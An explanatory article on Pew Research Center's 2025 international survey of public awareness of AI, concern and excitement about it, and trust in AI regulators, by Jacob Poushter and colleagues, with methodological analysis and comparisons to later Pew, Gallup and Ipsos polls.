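# Jacob Poushter and Pew's Global Surveys of Public Attitudes Toward AI

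## Jacob Poushter and how Pew surveys opinion across countries

Jacob Poushter is an associate director at Pew Research Center, a US organisation that runs opinion polls. His field is international survey research, which involves asking people in many countries the same questions and comparing their answers. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), published that October, covers how much adults in 25 countries had heard about artificial intelligence (AI), whether its spread made them concerned or excited, and which governments they trusted to regulate it.

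The report matters mostly for its reach. Internet polls about AI are cheap to run, but they leave out people who are seldom or never online, who can be a large part of the public in poorer countries. Pew interviewed people in person in ten of the 25 countries, including India, Nigeria and Kenya, and asked the same questions there as in Germany or Japan. The results also gave Pew's researchers a starting point for a larger survey of 37 countries, which they published in September 2026.

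According to his Pew Research Center staff biography, Poushter has a bachelor's degree in history from Williams College and a master's degree in international affairs from American University. Much of his work is on the Global Attitudes Survey, Pew's yearly survey of public opinion in many countries, for which he develops topics, designs questionnaires, manages projects and analyses data. His earlier work was mainly on foreign affairs, including the image of the United States abroad, perceptions of global threats, relations between Americans and Germans, and differences between elite and public opinion. The studies listed with the biography also cover support for same-sex marriage in 32 places and Americans' confidence in the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The listed study closest to AI is about WhatsApp and Facebook use in eight countries in Latin America, Africa and South Asia.

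Pew takes no policy positions. It describes itself as a nonpartisan, nonadvocacy "fact tank" and is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder. When Poushter and his co-authors write that more people are concerned than excited about AI, they are reporting survey answers, which is not evidence of their own views. In December 2025 Poushter presented the findings, with contributions from Moira Fagan and Manolo Corichi, to the Global Relations Forum (GIF, from its Turkish initials), a Turkish foreign-policy association. The summary of the talk in GIF's *Online Meeting on "How People Around the World View AI"* (2025) lists the topics, including what public perceptions might imply for policymaking, and attributes no opinion about AI to Poushter.

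Many people worked on the survey. The acknowledgments name 31, from methodologists to graphic designers, and three outside organisations directed the fieldwork.

### Whom Pew interviewed, and how

Pew asked its AI questions outside the United States as part of its Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey. A total of 28,333 adults in 24 countries took part between January 8 and April 26, 2025, an average of about 1,180 per country. Gallup, Langer Research Associates and the Social Research Centre ran the interviews by telephone, face to face or online, depending on the country.

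| Survey mode | Countries | Share giving no answer on concern or excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Canada, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, UK | 1% to 6% |
| Face to face | Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey | 5% to 26% |
| Online panel | Australia | 0% |
| Mostly online, some by telephone | United States | 1% |

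The right-hand column shows the share of respondents who gave no answer when asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. The figures come from the topline, Pew's published table of exact question wordings and answer percentages. India had the highest share, 26%, followed by Turkey and Nigeria at 20% each and Israel at 16%. Among the countries surveyed by telephone, the highest share was 6%, in Poland.

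Interview mode is probably not the whole reason, since Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico were also surveyed face to face and stayed at 5% or 6%. But mode is hard to separate from wealth in this survey. All 13 countries surveyed by telephone are high-income by the World Bank's classification, while Israel is the only high-income country among the ten surveyed face to face. So when Kenya and Germany differ, part of the difference may come from how people were interviewed rather than from their opinions. People often give a more polite answer to a stranger at the door than to a web form, and a question about trusting one's own government seems especially prone to this. The size of the effect is unknown because Pew did not run two modes side by side in these countries.

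Pew also makes compromises when it compares groups within countries. In middle-income countries, it counts people with at least an upper secondary education as having more education, while in high-income countries they need some education beyond secondary school. To measure ideology, Pew asked respondents in most countries to place themselves on a scale from extreme left to extreme right, but in Japan and South Korea it used a scale from progressive to conservative. It did not ask about ideology in India, Indonesia and Kenya, so its findings about "the right" exclude those countries.

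### The two American samples

For the United States, Pew used its American Trends Panel, a standing group of randomly recruited adults who answer surveys regularly, mostly online. To recruit members, Pew first mails letters to randomly selected home addresses from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, Pew picks the adult with the next birthday.

In the United States, Pew asked the AI questions in two separate surveys. From March 24 to 30, 2025, 3,605 panel members answered the questions about trust in regulators, and from June 9 to 15, 5,023 members answered the questions about awareness and feelings. Each U.S. percentage can be compared with those of other countries, but Pew could not relate Americans' feelings about AI to their trust in regulators because the answers came from different samples. In the other 24 countries, the same people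 answered both sets of questions, so Poushter and colleagues could check whether people who are excited about AI are more trusting. They left the United States out of that analysis and report a link between excitement and trust in 19 of the 24 countries.

Close to nine in ten of the panel members Pew invited took part each time, but that rate doesn't count people who never joined the panel or had left it. For the March survey, 11% of those approached had responded to the recruitment survey, 73% of those then invited had agreed to join, 35% of those who joined were still active, and 89% of the members invited to this survey completed it. Multiplying these rates gives about 2.5%, which Pew reports as a cumulative response rate of 3%.

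### Weighting and sampling error

Pew deals with this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample resembles the population. Each panel member starts with a weight that reflects their chance of being recruited. Pew then adjusts the weights to match known figures for age, gender, education, race, region, religion, party affiliation, frequency of internet use and several other things, and trims the most extreme weights so that a few people can't sway the result. Weighting also corrects deliberate imbalances. In both surveys, Pew invited every non-Hispanic Asian panel member to have enough of them to study separately, but in the national figures their answers count only in proportion to their share of the adult population.

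Pew adjusted its two American samples slightly differently. In June it also matched the sample to turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election, while in March it used voter registration.

Weights can correct only for traits that someone has measured in the population. If people who join a survey panel are more at ease with technology than others of the same age, schooling and internet habits, adjusting for those traits will not remove the difference, which could skew the results of a survey about AI. A low response rate makes such a bias possible but does not show that it exists.

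Sampling error is the part of the uncertainty that statisticians can calculate. It arises because a different random draw of people would have given slightly different percentages. Pew puts the margin at plus or minus 1.9 percentage points for the March sample and 1.6 for the June sample, at the 95% level of confidence: in about 95 of 100 such draws, the sample's percentage would fall within that distance of the true one. For a simple random sample of 3,605 people the formula is

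1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,605) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points.

Unequal weights raise the margin of error from 1.6 to 1.9 points. Smaller groups have wider margins, such as 4.2 points for the 761 Americans aged 18 to 29 in the June sample. The margin on the gap between two answers to one question is also wider, up to about twice that for a single answer. The shares of Americans who trust (44%) and distrust (47%) their own country to regulate AI are therefore too close to rank.

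Samples outside the United States were smaller. The same formula gives a margin of about 2.9 points for 1,180 people, but the real margin is higher because of weighting and because face-to-face interviews are usually clustered in selected localities. In Italy 50% were more concerned than excited, compared with 49% in Australia and 48% in Brazil, but the samples are too small to rank the three countries reliably. Pew also warns that the margin of error does not cover the effects of question wording or practical difficulties in fieldwork.

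### The cross-country median

To sum up 25 countries in one number, Pew uses a cross-country median: it puts the countries' percentages in order and takes the middle one. The question about the European Union makes a good example. It asked how much trust people had in the EU to regulate the use of AI effectively, and Pew adds together those who answered "a lot" and "some". In the nine member states surveyed, from lowest to highest, the results were:

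| Greece | Italy | Poland | France | Sweden | Hungary | Spain | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 42% | 44% | 47% | 54% | 56% | 61% | 68% | 71% |

Four countries lie below Sweden and four above it, so the median is Sweden's 54%. Across all 25 countries, the median is 53%, the figure for South Korea, which ranks thirteenth. Germany's 71% combines the 22% who have "a lot" of trust with the 48% who have "some". The rounded figures add up to only 70% because Pew adds them before rounding.

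The median of an even number of countries is usually the midpoint between the two middle values. Among the 16 countries outside the EU, those are India's 44% and South Korea's 53%, which gives 48.5%. Pew published 48%, presumably because it again worked from unrounded numbers.

Each country counts once in this procedure, whatever its population. India has more than a hundred times as many people as Greece, but the 25-country median would have risen from 53% to 54% if trust in the EU had been 70% in India instead of 44%, or 70% in Greece instead of 38%. If India's figure had dropped to 10%, the median would not have changed, because India was already in the lower half.

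This makes the median a sensible way to describe a typical country, and it limits the effect of one extreme result. It does not give the share of all people in the 25 countries who hold a view. "A median of 53% of adults" is easily misread as "53% of adults", and the two figures could be very different. The plain average of the same 25 percentages, which also counts every country equally, is slightly lower, at about 50%.

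Medians for the separate answers to a question also need not add up to 100%, because Pew orders the countries afresh for each answer and a different country can land in the middle each time. On feelings about AI, the medians are 34% more concerned than excited, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited than concerned, which add up to 92%. Nonresponse, with a median of 3%, accounts for only part of the remaining 8%. The 34% is the Dutch figure, but the 42% comes from Poland and South Africa, which tie; the Dutch figure for that answer is 48%. No country in the survey had the combination 34, 42 and 16.

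### The 2026 survey

Laura Silver, Richard Wike, Moira Fagan and Jordan Lippert published *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* on September 17, 2026, with results from 37 countries. They describe it as building on the 25-country report. It covers awareness, concern and trust in regulators again, and adds questions about jobs and economic inequality. Poushter is not an author. Fagan helped write both reports, and the first report's acknowledgments list the other three, including Wike as director of Pew's global attitudes research.

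The median could rise or fall between the 2025 and 2026 reports without anyone having changed their mind. It is the result for the middle country, which was the thirteenth of 25 in 2025 and is the nineteenth of 37 in 2026, and the added countries change which country holds that place. Evidence of change therefore has to come from countries that Pew surveyed both times, compared one by one or through a median over that same set.

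## Awareness of AI, concern and excitement

Pew's findings on how people feel about AI come from two consecutive questions. Pew first explained that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", gave "recognizing speech or pictures" as an example, and asked whether people had heard or read "a lot, a little, or nothing at all" about it. It then asked how, overall, "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel". People could answer that they were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

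The definition was a little dated by 2025. Phones could recognise speech and pictures years before chatbots such as ChatGPT appeared. Respondents who used a chatbot every day may also have pictured something quite different from those hearing of AI for the first time.

| Country | Heard a lot | Mainly concerned | Equally concerned and excited | Mainly excited | No answer on feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
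| United States | 47% | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% |
| Italy | 45% | 50% | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Australia | 44% | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| Brazil | 22% | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Greece | 34% | 47% | 39% | 10% | 3% |
| Canada | 41% | 45% | 45% | 9% | 1% |
| UK | 41% | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Argentina | 24% | 39% | 41% | 13% | 6% |
| Spain | 30% | 39% | 38% | 19% | 3% |
| Poland | 34% | 37% | 42% | 15% | 6% |
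| Mexico | 19% | 35% | 47% | 13% | 6% |
| France | 52% | 35% | 49% | 15% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 46% | 34% | 48% | 16% | 1% |
| Hungary | 38% | 33% | 47% | 18% | 2% |
| Indonesia | 18% | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% |
| Kenya | 12% | 31% | 43% | 17% | 10% |
| Sweden | 46% | 31% | 45% | 22% | 2% |
| South Africa | 30% | 30% | 42% | 18% | 10% |
| Germany | 51% | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Japan | 53% | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
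| Turkey | 19% | 26% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| Israel | 36% | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| India | 14% | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |
| 25-country median | 34% | 34% | 42% | 16% | 3% |

### How much people had heard

In the median country, 34% had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing at all. Awareness tends to be higher in richer countries. Poushter and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between the share who had heard a lot and gross domestic product per person, which is about $86,000 in the United States and $2,200 in Kenya. A linear fit across the 25 countries would account for about two-thirds of the variation in that share.

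South Korea is the clearest exception, a rich country where only 21% had heard a lot about AI, about the same as in Brazil. The figure is low mostly because of older people. Only 6% of South Koreans aged 50 and over had heard a lot, compared with 52% of those under 35. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as "a lot", and Pew did not test what they knew.

Pew asked everyone how AI made them feel, including people who said they had heard nothing about it. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing at all about AI, but only 10% gave no answer to the question on feelings. At least 39% of Kenyan adults therefore reported a feeling about something they said they had never heard of before the interview. The same subtraction gives at least 38% in Indonesia. These answers may be sincere reactions to a one-sentence definition, but they are probably less settled than the answers of people who had followed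 the subject.

### Does concern outweigh excitement?

According to the report's subtitle, more people are concerned than excited about AI. This is correct as a comparison of the two one-sided answers, with medians of 34% concerned and 16% excited. The concerned outnumber the excited in 23 of the 25 countries. The exceptions are South Korea and Israel, where the excited lead by six and eight points respectively. The concerned lead by only three points in India and four in Nigeria.

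But the comparison leaves out the largest group, the 42% who are equally concerned and excited. Adding that group to either side makes that side a majority. In the median country, about 81% are at least as concerned as excited, and about 59% are at least as excited as concerned.

Poushter and colleagues do point out the size of the middle group. They write that it is the largest in 15 of the 25 countries, although a plain count of the topline gives 18, with a tie in Canada. They don't explain the difference, but significance testing is a likely reason. The three narrowest leads for the middle answer are in Argentina (41% to 39%), Poland (42% to 37%) and Israel (34% to 29%), and leaving those out gives 15. For a simple random sample of 1,180 people, the average size outside the United States, the margin of error on Poland's five-point gap is

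1.96 × √((0.42 + 0.37 − 0.05²) / 1,180) ≈ 0.051, or 5.1 points.

Poland's lead falls just short of that. Israel's margin by the same formula is 4.5 points, but a modest allowance for weighting and clustered interviews would raise it above five. The UK's seven-point lead, the next narrowest, would probably still exceed its margin after such an allowance.

### Missing answers and the Indian case

India looks like one of the least worried countries, with 19% mainly concerned, but 26% gave no answer. If only the 74% who answered are counted, the figures become:

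- mainly concerned: 19 / 74 ≈ 26%
- mainly excited: 16 / 74 ≈ 22%
- equally concerned and excited: 39 / 74 ≈ 53%

India then moves just above Israel in the ranking of concern, and the middle group becomes a majority. This calculation assumes that people who gave no answer would have split the same way as the rest, which may be wrong. Without that assumption, the share of Indians who are mainly concerned could be anywhere from 19% to 45%.

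Counting only people who answered leaves the median share who are mainly concerned at about 34% across all 25 countries, so missing answers do not change the overall finding. They matter more in comparisons of high-income and middle-income countries. In the published figures, the median is 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones. Excluding missing answers narrows that gap from five points to about four.

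Survey mode could also affect the countries' ranking. The United States and Australia, the two countries surveyed online, rank first (tied with Italy) and third for concern, and people elsewhere may have softened their answers out of politeness to an interviewer. People surveyed by telephone also have to remember the options, and often favour the last one they heard. If interviewers read the options in the order printed in the topline, the last was "equally concerned and excited", which would have moved some people out of the concerned group in the telephone countries. But mode can't be the main cause of high concern, since concern reached 50% in Italy and 47% in Greece by telephone, and 48% in Brazil face to face. The United States probably belongs in the most concerned group, but it is much less certain that it ranks first.

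### Age, gender, education and internet use

Differences within countries are often larger than those between them. The widest is in Greece, where 59% of people aged 50 and over are mainly concerned, compared with 45% of those aged 35 to 49 and 18% of those under 35. Young Greeks are therefore about as likely to be mainly concerned as South Koreans overall, even though Greece ranks fifth for concern. Young Greeks are also more likely to have heard a lot about AI (68%, compared with 20% of the oldest group).

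In 19 countries, older adults are more likely than younger adults to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Pew's chart, although the report's overview gives the number as 18. The gap is 28 percentage points in Brazil, 24 in Japan and only seven in the United States. The six countries missing from the chart are India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and Turkey.

In ten of the 19 countries, including Greece, older people were also less likely to answer the question. People who don't answer lower the percentage for every answer in their group, so they can't have created the gap in concern, which is, if anything, wider among those with an opinion. But they can exaggerate the gap in excitement. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 are mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over, and part of that difference may come from older Israelis who gave no answer.

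In Greece, concern about AI differs almost as much by internet use as by age. Of Greeks who are online almost constantly, 20% are mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those who go online less often. The age and internet-use groups probably overlap heavily, since young people tend to be online most. Pew publishes each comparison separately, so readers cannot tell from its tables whether age or internet use matters more. Awareness also differs by internet use. In Poland, 68% of near-constant users have heard a lot about AI, compared with 26% of others.

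In some countries, women are more likely than men to be mainly concerned about AI (47% of women and 32% of men in the UK). In about half of the countries, men are more likely than women to have heard a lot about it (49% of men and 27% of women in Hungary). People with less education are more often mainly concerned in about half of the countries, though in several of those countries they were also less likely to answer.

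People who have heard a lot about AI also tend to be more excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of them are mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who have heard a little. Enthusiasts may read more about AI, so this difference doesn't show that information makes people enthusiastic. Comparisons between countries don't support that conclusion either, because people in richer countries have heard more about AI and are slightly more concerned.

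*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) finds that differences between countries account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes toward AI, so knowing someone's country does little to predict their views. The paper uses a different survey, the 2024 International Social Survey Programme, which is run by a collaboration of research institutes. The data cover 29 countries and include attitudes toward job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery.

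### What people were concerned about

Pew asked how people felt about AI in "daily life", but not why. Someone who dislikes automated customer service and someone who expects AI to escape human control could both answer "more concerned than excited". "Daily life" probably brings customer service to mind sooner than catastrophe, and a person could enjoy AI at home and still fear where it is heading. The 34% therefore doesn't measure how many people fear disaster, and the share who do could be higher or lower.

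Other pollsters have asked more specific questions. Bautista and colleagues found that 57% of adults would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, about half would be uncomfortable with an operation performed by a robot, and roughly six in ten worried that AI would take over many jobs. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, when the polling firm Public First recorded people's reasons for concern, respondents often named job losses, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors, and many described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Pew's question can't separate these fears from milder complaints.

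### What changed by 2026

In their 37-country report, Lippert and colleagues found that awareness of AI was growing and that concern was growing "in some places", which is a much weaker finding than a worldwide rise in concern. They also found that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. There were already signs of this in the 2025 data.

Both surveys included the United States, and Pew has asked Americans the same question every year since 2021. The table gives the percentages who were mainly concerned, as reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

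| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30 to 49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50 to 64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Almost all of the national increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. The two-point rise from 2025 to 2026 is within sampling error and only returns the figure to its 2023 level. Excitement has fallen from 18% to 9% since 2021.

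Overall concern in the United States has been flat since 2023, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30, to 55%, and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Samples of young adults are small, but a rise of 16 points in two years is probably too large to be chance. Young Americans are now more concerned than people in their fifties, the reverse of the Greek pattern. McClain (2026) reported in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that they are also the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. The American gender gap resembles the British one. Park (2026) found in *The Gender Gap in AI* that women are more sceptical than men about what AI will do to their lives, although both now use chatbots at similar rates.

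Expectations about jobs may partly explain the change among the young. The share of Americans under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among all adults it rose from 64% to 71%, while only 5% expected more jobs. That made the United States the third most pessimistic of the 37 countries in Pew's international survey, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Across those countries, more people expected AI to cut jobs than to add them, and Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, noted that this view was more common in high-income than middle-income countries.

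In a June 2026 Pew survey of Americans, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs but only 52% were mainly concerned about AI, so at least 19% expected fewer jobs without being mainly concerned.

### Why Gallup found more optimism

Less than a week after Pew's 2026 report came out, Gallup published a survey with nearly the opposite result. Diego-Rosell (2026) reported in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries. Chalfant (2026) wrote in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings led in 34 of them. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to Gault (2026) in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. Gallup ran the survey with Microsoft, which sells AI products, but differences in design explain much of the disagreement between the two surveys, without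 any need to suspect bias.

The results depend heavily on how a survey treats people with mixed feelings. Gallup compared positive feelings with negative ones, while Pew offered a middle answer, which a large share of the public chose. In Germany in 2025, 29% were mainly concerned, 17% mainly excited and 53% equally both. If 33 of those 53 points leaned positive, positive views would outnumber negative ones. In the United States in 2026, the 9% who were mainly excited and the 37% in the middle group add up to 46%, less than the 52% who were mainly concerned. American pessimism should therefore appear under almost any wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different questions and found more negative than positive views in every one.

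The wording probably matters too, because "excited" is a stronger word than "concerned." A person who finds AI useful and feels quietly hopeful about it might not call that feeling excitement. Pew got a more positive result in 2020, when it asked whether AI was a good or bad thing for society. Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that views were mixed overall, but that majorities in most of the Asian publics called it good. A person can think AI is good for society and still be more concerned than excited about it, so the 2020 figures can't be used as an earlier point in the same trend.

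The two surveys also differ in whose answers they count. Gallup's results on what people expect from AI cover only adults who are aware of it, according to Chalfant. In 25 countries, majorities of that group said AI would improve their daily lives. Pew's percentages include people who had never heard of AI and people who gave no answer. Since Pew found that people who have heard the most about AI are often the most excited, leaving out the unaware probably makes a country look more optimistic. Lau and Nugroho acknowledge in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that comparing countries on this topic is hard, because a question that is easy for people in one country may confuse people in another.

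Both surveys covered 37 countries in 2026, but the lists differed. Gallup's included Egypt and Palestine, and Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that he had not yet seen results from Germany and France. Gallup eventually plans to cover 140 countries, so its count of optimistic countries is provisional. But the choice of countries can't explain most of the gap, since excitement outweighed concern in only two of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025.

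Diego-Rosell called worry about AI "a uniquely Western phenomenon" and named the Netherlands, Canada and the UK among the most worried countries. Pew's 2025 results only partly fit this. Canada was well above the median for concern, but the Netherlands was at the median and Brazil was close to the top. Dutch opinion may have shifted in a year. Gallup's measure of worry may also include people who told Pew they were equally concerned and excited, as 48% of the Dutch did.

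Ipsos, another international polling company, had results between the two. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often felt both. Pollsters can find that overlap only by recording each feeling separately. The people who feel both are probably much the same group as those who choose Pew's middle answer. Ipsos's survey is likely to show somewhat more excitement than the whole population feels, because it is run online and Pew's data show that people who are online almost constantly are more excited than the rest.

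## Whom people trust to regulate AI

Poushter and colleagues also asked how much trust people had in four actors "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively": their own country, the EU, the United States and China. People could answer a lot, some, not too much or none, and Pew counts the last two together as distrust. It reports "not sure" as an answer in its own right, separate from people who gave no answer. The medians across the 25 countries were:

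| Regulator | Trust | Distrust | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 12% |
| EU | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 11% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

People trust their own country and the EU most to regulate AI, and the two are nearly level. People in ten countries trust their own country more by at least five points, and people in four trust the EU more by at least that much. In the other 11, the gap is four points or less, which is mostly too small to rank the two.

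The medians hide very large differences between countries. The next table gives the share who trust each actor.

| Country | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |

Indians trust their own country to regulate AI more than any other public surveyed, with 71% having "a lot" of trust. Greeks trust their own country the least, and trust even China more. Nigerians and Kenyans also rank their own countries last of the four, Nigerians by a wide margin and Kenyans by only four points.

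Politeness to interviewers may have raised Indians' reported trust in their own country. But it probably did not have a strong effect everywhere Pew interviewed face to face, since Nigerians rated their own country 33 points below the United States and China.

### The EU's lead over the United States

The EU's 16-point lead over the United States comes from the richer countries. Splitting Pew's published percentages by income group gives these medians:

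| Countries | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 high-income | 55% | 54% | 36% | 21.5% |
| 9 middle-income | 54% | 42% | 50% | 39% |

In the middle-income group, more people trust the United States than the EU, and China is only three points behind the EU. So the finding that more people trust the EU than the United States holds for the 25 countries together, but a survey with more middle-income countries could have found the reverse. Trust in one's own country hardly differs between the income groups.

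Income also explains the difference between EU members and other countries in how much people trust the EU. The median is 54% among the nine members surveyed and 48% elsewhere. All nine members are high-income countries, and the seven high-income countries outside the EU (Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the United States) also have a median of 54%. Living under EU law seems to make little difference to the typical level of trust.

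People who don't trust a regulator may be unsure about it rather than distrustful. In both Japan and the United States, 43% trust the EU to regulate AI. But 40% of Americans distrust it, compared with 21% of Japanese, because 37% of Japanese are unsure. Many Argentines are also unsure about the EU (34%), while 31% trust it and 35% distrust it. Fewer Japanese are unsure about China, which 7% trust on AI and 73% do not.

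### Party, ideology, age and excitement

In most of the countries, people who support the governing party are more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. Pew counted people as supporters if they identified with any party in power at the time of the survey, and counted everyone else, including people who named no party, as nonsupporters. A change of government could therefore raise or lower these groups' trust without any change in AI policy.

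The partisan pattern is clear in the United States. In March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

In 15 countries, including the United States, people on the right trust the United States to regulate AI more than people on the left do. The gap is widest in Australia, where 53% of the right and 15% of the left trust it. In Spain, the figures are 45% and 21%. Turkey is the exception, with 16% on the right and 30% on the left. Australians on both sides were probably judging the American government of the day rather than its AI policy.

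Trust in the EU, by contrast, tends to be higher on the left. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trust it to regulate AI, compared with 61% on the right. Supporters of right-wing populist parties also trust the EU less. Pew counts anyone with a favourable view of a party as a supporter, whether or not they vote for it.

| Party | Trust in the EU among supporters | Among people with an unfavourable view |
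|---|---|---|
| Alternative for Germany (AfD) | 43% | 78% |
| Sweden Democrats | 39% | 60% |
| Fidesz (Hungary) | 45% | 65% |
| National Rally (France) | 38% | 52% |
| Party for Freedom (Netherlands) | 60% | 72% |

Trust in the EU to regulate AI still depends a good deal on nationality. Dutch supporters of the Party for Freedom trust it more than French opponents of the National Rally do. In 19 countries, people with more education are also more likely to trust the EU. In the UK, 67% of those with a postsecondary education trust it, compared with 49% of others.

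In 19 countries, adults under 35 are more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China to regulate AI. In Spain, 54% of the younger group trust it, compared with 21% of the older group. Older people in several of these countries were more often unsure, so part of the gap reflects uncertainty rather than distrust. Young people in most countries also have a better opinion of China in general. Young adults are also more likely to trust the United States in ten countries, but the pattern is weaker.

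People who are mainly excited about AI tend to trust all four actors (their own country, the EU, the United States and China) to regulate it more than people who are mainly concerned do. In Greece, 51% of the mainly excited trust their own country to regulate AI, compared with 16% of the mainly concerned, and 62% and 30% trust the EU. In Brazil, 58% of the mainly excited and 30% of the mainly concerned trust the United States. In Mexico, 56% and 32% trust China.

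One explanation is that people worry less about AI when they think someone competent is in charge. But Pew found the link for trust in rival powers with very different governments, which suggests a simpler explanation, that some people are more trusting or optimistic than others, whatever the subject. Both could be true, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate them.

### Regulation or general reputation?

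People's trust in each actor to regulate AI closely follows their overall opinion of that actor, which is the strongest reason to doubt that these answers are about regulation. Of Turks with a favourable view of the United States, 57% trust it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the Turkish figures are 55% and 21%. In Poland, 61% of people who like the EU trust it on AI, compared with 17% of those who don't. Pew found this link for China in every country, for the United States in every country outside the US, and for the EU in nearly every country.

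India gives a second reason. Only 46% of Indian adults had heard even a little about AI, but 89% trusted India to regulate it. Even if everyone who had heard of AI was among the trusting, at least

89 − 46 = 43%

of Indian adults trusted their country to regulate a technology that they did not report having heard of. They can hardly have been judging Indian rules on AI. They were probably expressing confidence in India, or in its government, and might have given much the same answer about nuclear power or food safety.

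The answers are still informative. Indians clearly distinguished between the four actors, with trust ranging from 89% for India to 27% for China. General opinion of a country also doesn't always determine whether people trust it on AI. Among Turks who like the United States, more than four in ten did not say they trust it on AI.

The question is best read as a measure of whose authority people would accept. People seldom study a regulator's work before deciding whether to go along with it, and they rely heavily on its general reputation. If the United States proposed international rules for AI, it would presumably face more public suspicion in France, where 71% distrust it to regulate AI, than in India, where 17% do. This is useful to know even if few people in either country could describe an AI law. But the answers can't show whether people think a regulator is doing its job well, or whether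 they want stricter rules.

### Three ways of asking Americans

Pew asked about trust in a country, and people may distinguish a country from its government. Results from the United States suggest that the difference is large.

| Question | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, March 2025: own country to regulate AI effectively | 44% | 47% |
| Ipsos: government to regulate AI responsibly | 31% | – |
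| Pew, February 2026: government regulation of AI | at most 33% | 67% |

The last row comes from Pew Research Center's (2026) survey of 5,119 adults on the American Trends Panel, carried out from February 17 to 23. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI, and 59% did not trust companies to manage it responsibly. The 33% is 100% minus 67%, so it would include anyone who gave no answer.

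In Pew's March 2025 survey, 47% of Americans distrusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 67% in its survey 11 months later. The "not sure" answer, which 9% chose in the earlier survey, could explain part of this 20-point gap. But if all of them had said they distrusted the country, distrust would have reached only 56%. The remaining 11 points must come from the wording, the time between the surveys, or both.

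Wording probably explains much of the difference, because the two questions that mention the government got similar results even though different companies asked them. People asked about "the United States" may think of courts, universities and engineers as well as the president and Congress. The adverbs may matter too, since a person could think a government can regulate AI effectively but doubt that it would do so responsibly. If the word "country" raises trust elsewhere as it seems to in the United States, the median of 55% overstates how many people trust their governments with AI. The effect could be small where people think well of the government, and no one appears to have tested it across the 25 countries.

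### China's lead in 2026

Lippert and colleagues returned to the subject in September 2026 in a chapter called "Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?" According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), China came first this time, with a median of 43% across seven middle-income countries trusting it, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. China was ahead of both in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

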